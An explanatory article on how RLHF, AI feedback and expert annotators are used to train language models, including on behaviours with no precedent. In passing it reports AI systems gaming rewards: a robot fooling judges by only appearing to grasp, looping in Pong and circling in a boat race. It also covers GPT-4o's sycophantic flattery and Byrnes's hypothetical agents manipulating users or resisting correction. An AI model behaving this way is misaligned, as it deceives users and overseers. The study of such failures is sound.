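# Expert human preferences and simulated feedback in training AI on new capabilities

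## What are preference data and simulated feedback, and when does a behaviour have no precedent?

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers tune it on judgements of which outputs are better. A judge compares two or more outputs for the same request and marks the best one. Preference data are the records of these choices, often including how strong the preference was or the reason for it. The judge can be an expert annotator, a contractor with no special background, or a second model. An expert annotator is a person with professional or advanced academic knowledge of a task whom a developer pays to judge, write or correct model outputs. Simulated feedback is any judgement, rating or user reaction that a model produces in place of a person.

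Both kinds of preference can feed the same training procedure, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the preferences and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. On familiar tasks, developers can test which source to trust by looking up good answers and counting the errors. This is much harder when a model starts doing something that has no earlier examples, ratings or agreed standards.

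### The RLHF loop

In RLHF, a model produces outputs, people compare them, a second model learns to predict the comparisons, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. RLHF uses comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and because, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

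Most later work copies OpenAI's version. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the text predictor GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The tuned model then wrote several answers to each prompt in a larger set, and a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently because ordering four answers gives six pairs, and ordering nine gives 36.

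The preferred answer in such data was judged better than the alternatives shown, but it is not necessarily right. Lambert points out that a model can learn from the ranking even if every answer in the set is wrong.

In the third step the developers fit a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If answers A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

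P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person will choose A is about 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each choice, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. When A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The program therefore adjusts the scores more in the second case, and over many thousands of pairs the scores settle where they best fit the judges' choices.

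In the OpenAI project, the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model therefore predicted a contractor's choices roughly as well as another contractor would have. That is a respectable result, but it also shows how much disagreement there is in the choices used as correct answers in training.

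The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it without a person reading it, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters towards answers with higher scores. Because a model can drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the answer becomes less probable under the model they started from. The developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the improved model's answers, fit a new reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

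Contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The paper cautions that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

### Where the method came from: a robot's backflip

Researchers had trained software agents from human ratings for years, but on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, extended this to neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Judges watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and marked the better clip, a tie, or "can't tell". The agent kept practising while the judges compared clips and the reward model updated. The researchers applied the formula given above to the total reward over each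 clip. They also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), called the task "simple to judge but challenging to specify". No reward function for the backflip existed, and when the team spent two hours writing one by hand for comparison, the robot trained on it also flipped, but less elegantly. The same method taught another robot to run on one leg (800 comparisons) and an agent in the driving game Enduro to keep level with other cars instead of passing them (about 1,300).

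The researchers gave the feedback for these new behaviours themselves and judged success by watching videos. The backflip shows that a person can teach a behaviour nobody has specified, but it is little evidence of how well an outsider would have done.

On the established tasks, Christiano and colleagues could compare human labels with perfect synthetic ones, because each task already had a reward function. They hid this function from the agent and used it to label whichever clip had earned more reward as the better one. On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, a useful hint for learning to walk. On most of the seven Atari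 games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only matched a synthetic set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the causes were labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace at which contractors worked. Each human result comes from a single training run, so differences on any one game are weak evidence.

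The synthetic labels came from the correct answer, not from a model's opinion of it, so the comparison measures how much human error worsens the results when the correct answer is already known, rather than how human feedback compares with simulated feedback. The backflip had no known correct answer to compute labels from, so the researchers needed a person to provide them.

The experiments also showed that human judges can be fooled. In one, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the judges rewarded it. OpenAI fixed this case by adding lines to the picture that made depth visible, but warned that the method is only as good as the judge's sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

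### Feedback from models

The main reason to replace people is cost. Lambert puts a single human preference at a dollar or more as of 2026, and a judgement from a strong model at less than a cent. Simulated feedback comes in three common forms:

- A model judge, also known as LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that receives instructions and one or more answers and returns a score or a verdict.
- A model-written rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a model drafts for a task, so that a grader can check an output against them one by one.
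- A user simulator is a model that plays the user in a conversation and may also rate it.

A model judge can replace the people who compare outputs, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the 2022 work that introduced the term RLAIF, or it can do the scoring that a reward model would otherwise do. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preferences as high-noise and low-bias, and synthetic ones as low-noise and high-bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias. If a model judge wrongly favours long answers, a million more of its labels will only reinforce that bias in the model being trained.

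Human and simulated feedback also overlap. Under the definition above, ordinary RLHF already contains simulated feedback, because once the reward model has been fitted, it scores every answer in place of a person. The methods differ in how recently a person last gave a judgement and what that judgement was about.

### Three senses of "no precedent"

"New" can mean at least three things here, and a judge who copes well with one may fail at another.

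*No reference output exists.* Nobody has yet produced a good answer, so there is nothing to compare a new one with. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the "unit distance" problem, which asks how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) described it as the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. No answer key could have contained the proof, but mathematicians could still judge it, and they substantially improved on it within weeks. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who wrote that people still played a vital role in "discussing, digesting, and improving this proof". The backflip is another example, because it had no reward function and no demonstration, but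 anyone could see whether it had worked.

*The output lies outside what the judge was trained on.* Such an output may be ordinary to everyone except the judge. This is a constant risk in RLHF, because training changes the outputs that the reward model has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the outputs it learned from and how well it predicts them on outputs from the model that RLHF produces. New styles, lengths, formats or loopholes can force the reward model to extrapolate.

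Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in Pong, in a test where they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The labels in that test came from the game's true reward, so human error did not cause the failure. The reward model had learned from early play and then had to score a different kind of play. This is one reason developers prefer comparisons of the current model's outputs over older ones.

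Language models show a similar problem. *LongRM* (2025) tested reward models and model judges on inputs of different lengths. Most did well on inputs of under 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the best came close to 100% accuracy on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, which is only a few pages, all of them fell below 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. Longer inputs are harder as well as less familiar, so a lack of training on them may not explain the whole drop. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the cause. It trained the same language model against 17 different reward models and found that results dropped significantly when a reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the language model. Results dropped even further when the two models were built on different base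 models, even with some reward models that had top scores on the benchmark. This second finding is more about the match between the two models than the novelty of any output, but both findings show that a reward model with a high score on a standard test may not be a useful judge in a particular training run.

*The output exceeds what the rater could do.* In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. A game of Go ends with a winner, so AlphaGo could learn from the result. If its training had depended instead on the commentators' preferences when the move was played, it would have learned not to play it.

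Many tasks produce no such result, or produce it too late to be useful. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with problems that no single expert can solve because they span several specialities. A specialist may still be able to say that one option is wrong, and the paper uses such partial verdicts from medicine and finance to evaluate models without a full answer key. A person who can't do a task may therefore still be able to judge it, as with the people who watched Hopper, none of whom could have controlled its joints through a flip by hand.

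These situations can overlap, but evidence about judges often bears on only one of them. A reward model that fails on a four-page document is failing on unfamiliar input, and a patient reader might judge the same answer easily. Mathematicians' success with the unit-distance proof shows that experts can assess a result nobody had produced before, at least in a field where each step of an argument can be checked. It is much weaker evidence that experts can judge something like AlphaGo's move, whose merit became clear only a hundred moves later.

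## Why is expert judgement said to be hard to replace for new capabilities?

People who say that experts are hard to replace may be making any of three arguments. First, nobody can learn from data what experts think of something they have not yet seen. Second, experts know things that they cannot put into an instruction. Third, for some behaviours the approval of informed people is itself the standard, so a prediction of their approval cannot take its place. Only the third argument would still matter if simulators became perfect predictors.

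### A simulator learns from the past

The argument about data runs like this:

1. A simulator of expert judgement learns from judgements that people have already made.
2. Those judgements include no verdicts on a behaviour that did not exist at the time.
3. Examples pin down a model's verdicts only on cases that resemble the examples.
4. So the simulator's verdict on a new behaviour is an extrapolation, and nobody knows how good it is until someone competent has judged the behaviour too.

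A small calculation illustrates the third premise. Suppose a reward model scores medical answers with the formula r = a·s + b·l, where s is the number of reliable sources and l is the length in pages. Suppose also that s and l were equal in every answer the experts have compared so far, so that an answer with two sources was always two pages long. Each score is then (a + b) times the shared number, and the experts' choices can determine only the sum a + b. A reward model that counts only sources (a = 1, b = 0) therefore gives every one of those choices the same probability as a model that counts only length (a = 0, b = 1).

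Now a new language model writes a one-page answer with three sources, and the alternative is a three-page answer with one source. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model that scores answers by number of sources gives an 88% chance that an expert will prefer the short, well-sourced answer, while the one that scores by length gives 12%. A million more comparisons of the old kind would not help tell the two reward models apart. A single expert choosing the well-sourced answer would make the first about seven times more credible relative to the second.

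Firms that sell expert data argue that expert judgement is hard to replace, and they profit from that argument. Mercor, which supplies human-made training data, tells customers that synthetic data alone is generally thought unable to push a model past the current frontier. A model trained on synthetic data picks up the errors and quirks of its "teacher" model, and models tend to prefer their own style when they rank outputs. Mercor concludes that developers need data from people for topics and styles that nobody has covered before. Its example of a missing capability is planning by AI agents, which the best models of the time did too badly to generate useful training examples.

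That example is now out of date. In early September 2026, Anthropic used a swarm of agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable code in 11 days, and by November it had cut this to 30 hours, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. These results don't show what data the agents learned from. Mercor's commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to check how widely the argument applies, and Mercor goes too far in applying it to synthetic data in general.

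AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written. It then generated a hundred million more by trying out steps in a formal proving system, which accepts valid steps and rejects invalid ones. Nearly all of its data was therefore synthetic, but it still went well beyond its human examples because the proving system, rather than the model, determined which attempts had worked. The argument about data applies instead to synthetic judgement, where no such check exists.

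Even there, a good reply is that models can apply general principles to new cases. A language model that acts as a judge has learned from far more than ratings, including textbooks, reviews, court opinions and arguments about what makes a diagnosis careful or a proof complete. It may be able to apply those standards to an output unlike any in its training data. People do the same. The mathematicians who assessed the unit-distance counterexample in 2026 had never seen it before either and had only past experience to draw on, so if the third premise showed that models cannot judge new things, it would also show that experts cannot.

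Experts have some advantages that don't depend on having seen the case before. They can try the output, ask a colleague, wait to see what happens and revise their criteria along the way. A model with tools and time can do some of this too, so the argument supports only a limited conclusion. A model judge may assess a new behaviour well, but its record on old behaviour doesn't establish that, and a developer needs at least some competent human verdicts on the new outputs to find out. The judge's own confidence is a poor substitute for those verdicts, because a judge and a generator built in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

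### Knowledge that experts cannot write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was that most people can pick out an acquaintance's face among thousands of strangers, but few could describe it well enough for someone else to do so. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and thought that all skilled work depends on it. A doctor, for example, may see that a patient is seriously ill before she can list the signs.

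Applied to AI training, the argument is:

1. Experts judge work in their field partly by tacit knowledge.
2. A model judge works from what people have put into words, in its instructions or in its training text.
3. So a model judge lacks part of what makes expert judgement good.

The second premise is roughly true of a model that receives a prompt or a list of criteria, but false of a model trained on experts' choices. Polanyi described something close to preference data. Police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and a witness who could not describe a face could put together a good likeness by choosing among them. Polanyi added that witnesses still could not explain how they matched the pictures to their memory. Their choices gave the police the information without an explanation.

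RLHF works the same way. The backflipping robot's reward model learned what a good flip looks like from people's choices alone. Because expertise is tacit, there is good reason to collect experts' comparisons instead of asking them only for written guidelines. But that isn't by itself a reason to keep collecting comparisons forever, since a model trained on enough of them may reproduce the pattern without anyone having stated it.

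With a new capability those comparisons don't exist yet, so this argument depends on the one about data. The written standards may not cover the new behaviour, and the unwritten ones haven't produced any data a model could learn from. Early on, people with a feel for the capability may be the only source of that knowledge.

However, a judgement that an expert cannot explain is hard for anyone else to check. To an outsider, a well-founded hunch looks much like a habit or a prejudice, and experts in some fields have a poor record of prediction. People come to trust tacit knowledge by seeing its results, but there are few results to go on for a new behaviour.

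### When approval is the standard

The argument about authority does not depend on any weakness of present models:

1. For many behaviours, developers want outputs that informed people would endorse after thinking about them.
2. What informed people would endorse is not a fact that stands complete before they consider the case. They settle it, at least in part, by considering it.
3. A simulator can predict their judgement but cannot make it for them.
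4. So where the two differ, the simulator is wrong, however well it predicted earlier cases.

Simulated feedback relates to expert judgement as an opinion poll relates to an election. A polling firm may predict fifty elections correctly, but its forecasts still don't decide who wins. If the next result differs from the forecast, the error is in the forecast.

This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. People's approval doesn't determine whether a bridge will stand or a drug will lower blood pressure, but it matters a great deal in deciding how frank a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving, or how much an AI tutor should help a struggling student before the help replaces learning. Most professional work involves both kinds of question. For example, whether a legal brief cites real cases is a matter of fact, but whether it is a good brief depends partly on what competent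 lawyers and their clients want from briefs.

The argument also doesn't require a person to look at every output. People can set a standard, let a model apply it a million times, and step in where cases are new or disputed, as long as the standard can be traced back to people who actually considered the matter. The argument leaves open which people those are. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on an episode in April 2025, says that no single default personality could capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. Specialists have a good claim to define competent work in their field, but a much weaker one to decide how everyone else would like to be spoken to.

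The argument also depends on preferences being informed. People may approve of something when they first see it and regret it once they know more. A simulator could in principle predict that later view, and the prediction might be more useful than the person's first reaction. The argument therefore supports relying on people's considered judgement, but not on their quick ratings.

### OpenAI's testers and the sycophantic update

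In the April 2025 episode, an expert hunch, user approval and a set of automated tests were in direct conflict. On 24 April, OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Such excessive agreement with the user is known as sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, the company had realised something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

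The reward used in training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

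Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets without any users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Internal experts also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". These testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, the company's written guidelines for model behaviour, but OpenAI says the job also takes "judgment and taste".

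Some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a subjective impression, even though the test results were good and users liked it. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks.

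The episode fits the argument from tacit knowledge fairly well, because the testers noticed a sign of trouble before they could say what the trouble was. It also exposes a weakness in the reply that models can apply general principles. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no person or test recognised the new behaviour as a case of it. A model judge instructed to look for sycophancy might well have caught the problem, but someone would first have had to think of giving it that instruction.

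The episode is, however, less direct evidence about human versus simulated feedback than it may seem, because the users whose approval prevailed were also people. They were reacting to their own conversations with the new version, while the testers were judging how the model ought to behave in general, so the conflict was mainly between quick approval and considered judgement. OpenAI reported no comparison between its testers and a model judge, so the episode doesn't show which would have done better.

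It is also a single case, which the company described in detail because the update went wrong. How much weight a tester's unease deserves depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they complain about every release, their complaints about this one carried no information. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but its account doesn't include what the testers thought of the others. One case can show that experts sometimes notice a problem that tests and user ratings miss, but not how often they do or how often they raise false alarms.

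OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. This response suggests that experts were needed for the difficult part, which was noticing the fault the first time. Once the vague impression had been identified as sycophancy, automated tests could check every later version for it.

### The case for measured outcomes

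David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, would take AlphaGo's 37th move as a reason to stop asking experts for opinions about moves, rather than to give them more time. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they say that training on human preferences relies on "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an agent's proposed action before anyone has seen the consequences. An agent trained this way usually hits a ceiling, because it can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues.

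Their alternative is the grounded reward, a signal that comes from the agent's environment. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design program from measurements of a material's strength. People are part of this environment too. In Silver and Sutton's example, someone who has eaten a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence, and this should lead to better recipes than an expert's opinion of the recipe on paper.

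They also argue from history that an agent learning only from human opinion has no way to move past current human thinking. An agent trained to reproduce expert reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

The argument is strong, but preference training is limited by what raters can recognise as better, not simply by what they can do themselves. That limit may be far above their own ability, as with the backflip, or just short of the best move, as with the Go commentators. Replacing experts with simulated ones does not remove the limit, because a model that has learned to imitate raters will undervalue the same strategies they do. Silver and Sutton's argument therefore applies to both human and simulated prejudgement.

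Grounded rewards can be slow to arrive. One example from their proponents is an agent that works to reduce global warming and learns from measurements of carbon dioxide, which would take years to show the effects of its actions. In such cases the developer needs an earlier estimate of whether a plan is promising, and that estimate is again a prejudgement, whether a person or a model makes it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises the objection that bears most directly on expert judgement. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents which learn mainly from experience will eventually become far more capable than people, but argues that they have no workable answer to what such an agent should be trying to do. A developer can measure how far a quantity has moved without knowing whether anybody wants it pursued by all available means. Byrnes imagines an agent whose goal is to improve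 its user's fitness, and which would ideally force the user to exercise forever. Less extreme cases already exist, such as the agent in a boat-racing game that collected points by circling instead of finishing the race.

Silver and Sutton partly foresaw this problem and proposed a reward with two levels. The agent learns from measured signals, while users' feedback on how satisfied they are adjusts which signals count and how much, so that a small amount of human data can steer a large amount of independent learning. Byrnes answers that this helps only if some mixture of the signals is safe for a sufficiently capable agent to maximise. If the agent instead maximises user satisfaction directly, it can do so by manipulating or coercing the user.

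Byrnes's darkest predictions concern future agents that plan well enough to resist correction, and he says they do not describe today's language models. But the modest part of his reply does not depend on such agents, and the GPT-4o update illustrates it. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals, and a thumbs-up from someone who has just read an answer is much closer to a report from the person who ate the cake than to an expert's view of the recipe. OpenAI added this kind of signal, and it probably helped to make the model worse. Silver and Sutton could fairly respond that a better measurement, such as how users were doing three months later, might have avoided the problem. But someone would have had to decide that three months of wellbeing mattered more than a moment's pleasure, which cannot be determined by measurement.

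Byrnes also points out that effective plans people don't understand can be seen as either progress or a hazard. This hardly matters in Go, where the rules define winning and a strange move can't harm anyone. Outside games, a rater may rate a strategy poorly because it is ahead of its time or because it is bad. Raters' distrust of strange strategies limits performance, but it also helps them catch the robot that only appears to grasp the ball. Experts therefore don't solve the problem Byrnes describes, and he does not claim that anyone has a solution. These difficulties do mean that the choice of what to measure can't be based on the measurements themselves.

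### Proofs that no person had to grade

Mathematics is the field where checking outcomes comes closest to replacing expert judgement. Proof assistants, of which Lean is the most widely used for AI work, are programs that check proofs written in a formal language, one logical step at a time. Quanta Magazine describes such checking as meant to remove expertise and persuasion from the process. It can also be stricter than human review. When the startup Axiom Math recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over many papers, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

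On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the computer scientist Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central conjectures of theoretical computer science. It implies that for a range of optimisation problems, even finding an approximate answer slightly better than a standard method gives is NP-hard, which puts it in a class of notoriously difficult computations. Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had yet been understood by any human. The proof of the conjecture came with a Lean certificate, so nobody had needed to judge the argument, or even follow it, to establish that it was correct.

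The proof of the local smoothing conjecture followed the same course. In 1991, the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed that waves can stay very sharply focused only for a short time. Yang (2026) reported in Chinese for the news site DoNews that OpenAI obtained the model's proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension.

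These proofs refute the argument about data where correctness is concerned. They had no precedent, but the checker worked without one because nobody had fitted it to past opinions of proofs. A developer who wants valid proofs has no reason to pay mathematicians to compare two of them and guess which is sounder.

The checker nonetheless establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms and assumptions used, as Seewoo Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why*. A person has to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians meant by the original question. Sometimes this is easy. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) looks at another result in the October release, which shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard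 mathematical library, so there is little room for a mismatch. In other projects the translation has gone wrong. In May 2026 Meta published what it presented as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors. Experts who examined Anthropic's version of Fermat's Last Theorem a few months later concluded that it was sound.

Leech and colleagues counted complete proof certificates for 42% of the 372 problems, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

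Lean does not measure importance either. It accepts a proof of a trivial identity as readily as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Leech and colleagues therefore rate significance, originality, usefulness to later work and practical value separately. For example, they call the zeta function result unprecedented in significance but see little originality and no practical value in it. They also note that the release as a whole covers 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, and add that the ranking reflects what AIs regard as the top 500. This ranking is simulated feedback on importance, and no checker can verify it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen (2026) reacted to an earlier batch of OpenAI results by writing that he felt the importance of these problems "in my bones". That describes tacit knowledge well, but Yuen had spent years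 on one of the problems himself, so a neutral observer might discount his reaction a little.

OpenAI's paper was weakest in clarity. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent many years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, read it on the evening of its release. In messages that Aaronson quotes, she said that it was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, that it had irrelevant citations, and that one construction was "alien craziness". She also asked one of OpenAI's models to reconstruct some of the central claims, and it did so by combining statements from all over the paper. So models can help with the explaining, even if the model that wrote the proof had not explained it well. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better citations and exposition in future releases and money for workshops on understanding the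 results. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the new manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" that outside experts would help turn into understanding.

One of the October results shows how quickly the method reaches its limits. Along with the local smoothing proof, OpenAI published work on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks, and a group of eminent physicists took on vetting it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had already objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed too little for anyone to tell whether its success would carry over to fields without a checker like Lean. Most of what developers want from models, from legal advice to conversation, has no such checker.

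The sharpest disputes were about OpenAI's conduct, and they would remain even if every proof were perfect. In August 2026, Howlett reported complaints about how the company had released ten earlier results, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Twenty-four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a letter of objection in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* (2026). OpenAI also appeared to have beaten two mathematicians to a problem they were already working on.

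Experts also disagreed on the answer. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson thought it untenable to demand that nobody solve open problems with AI, though he wanted mathematicians to press the companies to behave better. An advisory group of nine prominent researchers published recommendations at the end of September. Its first request was that companies stop testing their internal models on hard mathematical problems, according to Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI said that it had drawn on the group's advice and that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics. A simulator trained on mathematicians' opinions up to that summer would have had few settled views on these questions to learn from, because mathematicians were still working them out.

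## How is preference data gathered from skilled annotators?

Where no proof checker exists, a developer who wants expert judgement has to buy it, usually through a data vendor that finds the experts and manages their work. OpenAI did this on a small scale, using about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. Meta's effort was much larger. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the chat model of that name, reports more than 1.4 million comparisons.

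Developers have since turned increasingly to specialists, but they publish little about how they collect preference data from them. Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose developer has released all the human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public collection is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for which more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs of answers.

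### Recruiting and testing the judges

Vendors first screen annotators by their credentials. For HelpSteer3, the vendors Scale AI and Translated asked for a relevant degree from science and mathematics annotators, software engineering work experience from code annotators, and fluency from annotators working in the 13 languages other than English. The requirements were lower for general questions, which make up 46% of the dataset. Code annotators lived mainly in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%), while nearly 60% of science annotators lived in the United States.

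Many projects also test applicants, because a degree doesn't show that someone can judge a chatbot's answers consistently. OpenAI had applicants flag sensitive text and rank answers, then compared the results with its own researchers' labels, with a soft pass mark of 75% agreement. It also graded the answers that applicants wrote to delicate requests. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, used people with at least three years' practice, who sat an exam in their field and submitted a trial piece of work to a senior specialist. For *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how models handle value dilemmas in daily life, candidates had to score 85 out of 100 in a closed-book exam, then label 50 trial items and match an answer key with a kappa above 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

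Apart from the exams, these tests mostly measure how closely a candidate's judgement matches that of people already on the project. A behaviour without precedent has no answer key, and a candidate who notices something the examiners missed will lose marks for it. It is also unclear how much screening improves consistency. OpenAI hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors without testing them, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. But much of the screening focused on recognising harmful text, so the comparison doesn't prove that the screening failed.

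### Guidelines, prompts and answers

Annotators follow guidelines on how to weigh one quality against another. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same pair of answers could get opposite labels at the two stages. Meta collected preferences for helpfulness and safety separately, because instructions for making a bomb could be helpful but unsafe.

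Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, judges should also skip certain tasks, including requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, tasks that need knowledge from after July 2024, and tasks that the answering models had no means of doing, such as browsing the web. These rules are sensible for a public dataset, but they leave it without labels for much of the work that developers now hire specialists to judge, or for capabilities that were just emerging.

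Prompts come from both annotators and users. OpenAI's contractors wrote the first ones because few users were sending GPT-3 instructions, but customers supplied about 80% of the prompts used for its reward model. HelpSteer3 uses requests that people had sent to real chatbots. Developers now also pay for "stumpers", requests that the current model fails at, according to Ifeng's *Their new job is teaching AI to replace them* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, whose reporter interviewed more than 30 people in the business. Writing a stumper takes time and imagination because models often fail at unexpected tasks. For example, a model might pass an advanced physics exam but tell a traveller to change between two railway lines that don't connect.

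The answers that annotators compare should come from the model being trained. Meta took two answers from different variants of its current model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, so that the two answers would clearly differ. The HelpSteer3 dataset is meant for anyone to use, so its answers come from 17 models, with two different models answering each prompt.

### Grading the difference

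HelpSteer3's judges rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or said that neither answer was valid. Meta's judges had to choose one answer and say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure").

The grades carry real information. On Meta's helpfulness data, the reward model for helpfulness picked the judge's choice in 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of those in the lowest grade, which is little better than tossing a coin. Meta also used the grade in training, by subtracting a margin m from the gap between the scores:

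penalty = −log P, where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB − m)))

If the preferred answer A scores 1 point higher than the other answer and m is 0, the penalty is 0.31, as in ordinary reward modelling. If the judge marked the difference as large and m is, say, 1, the penalty for the same score difference is 0.69, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

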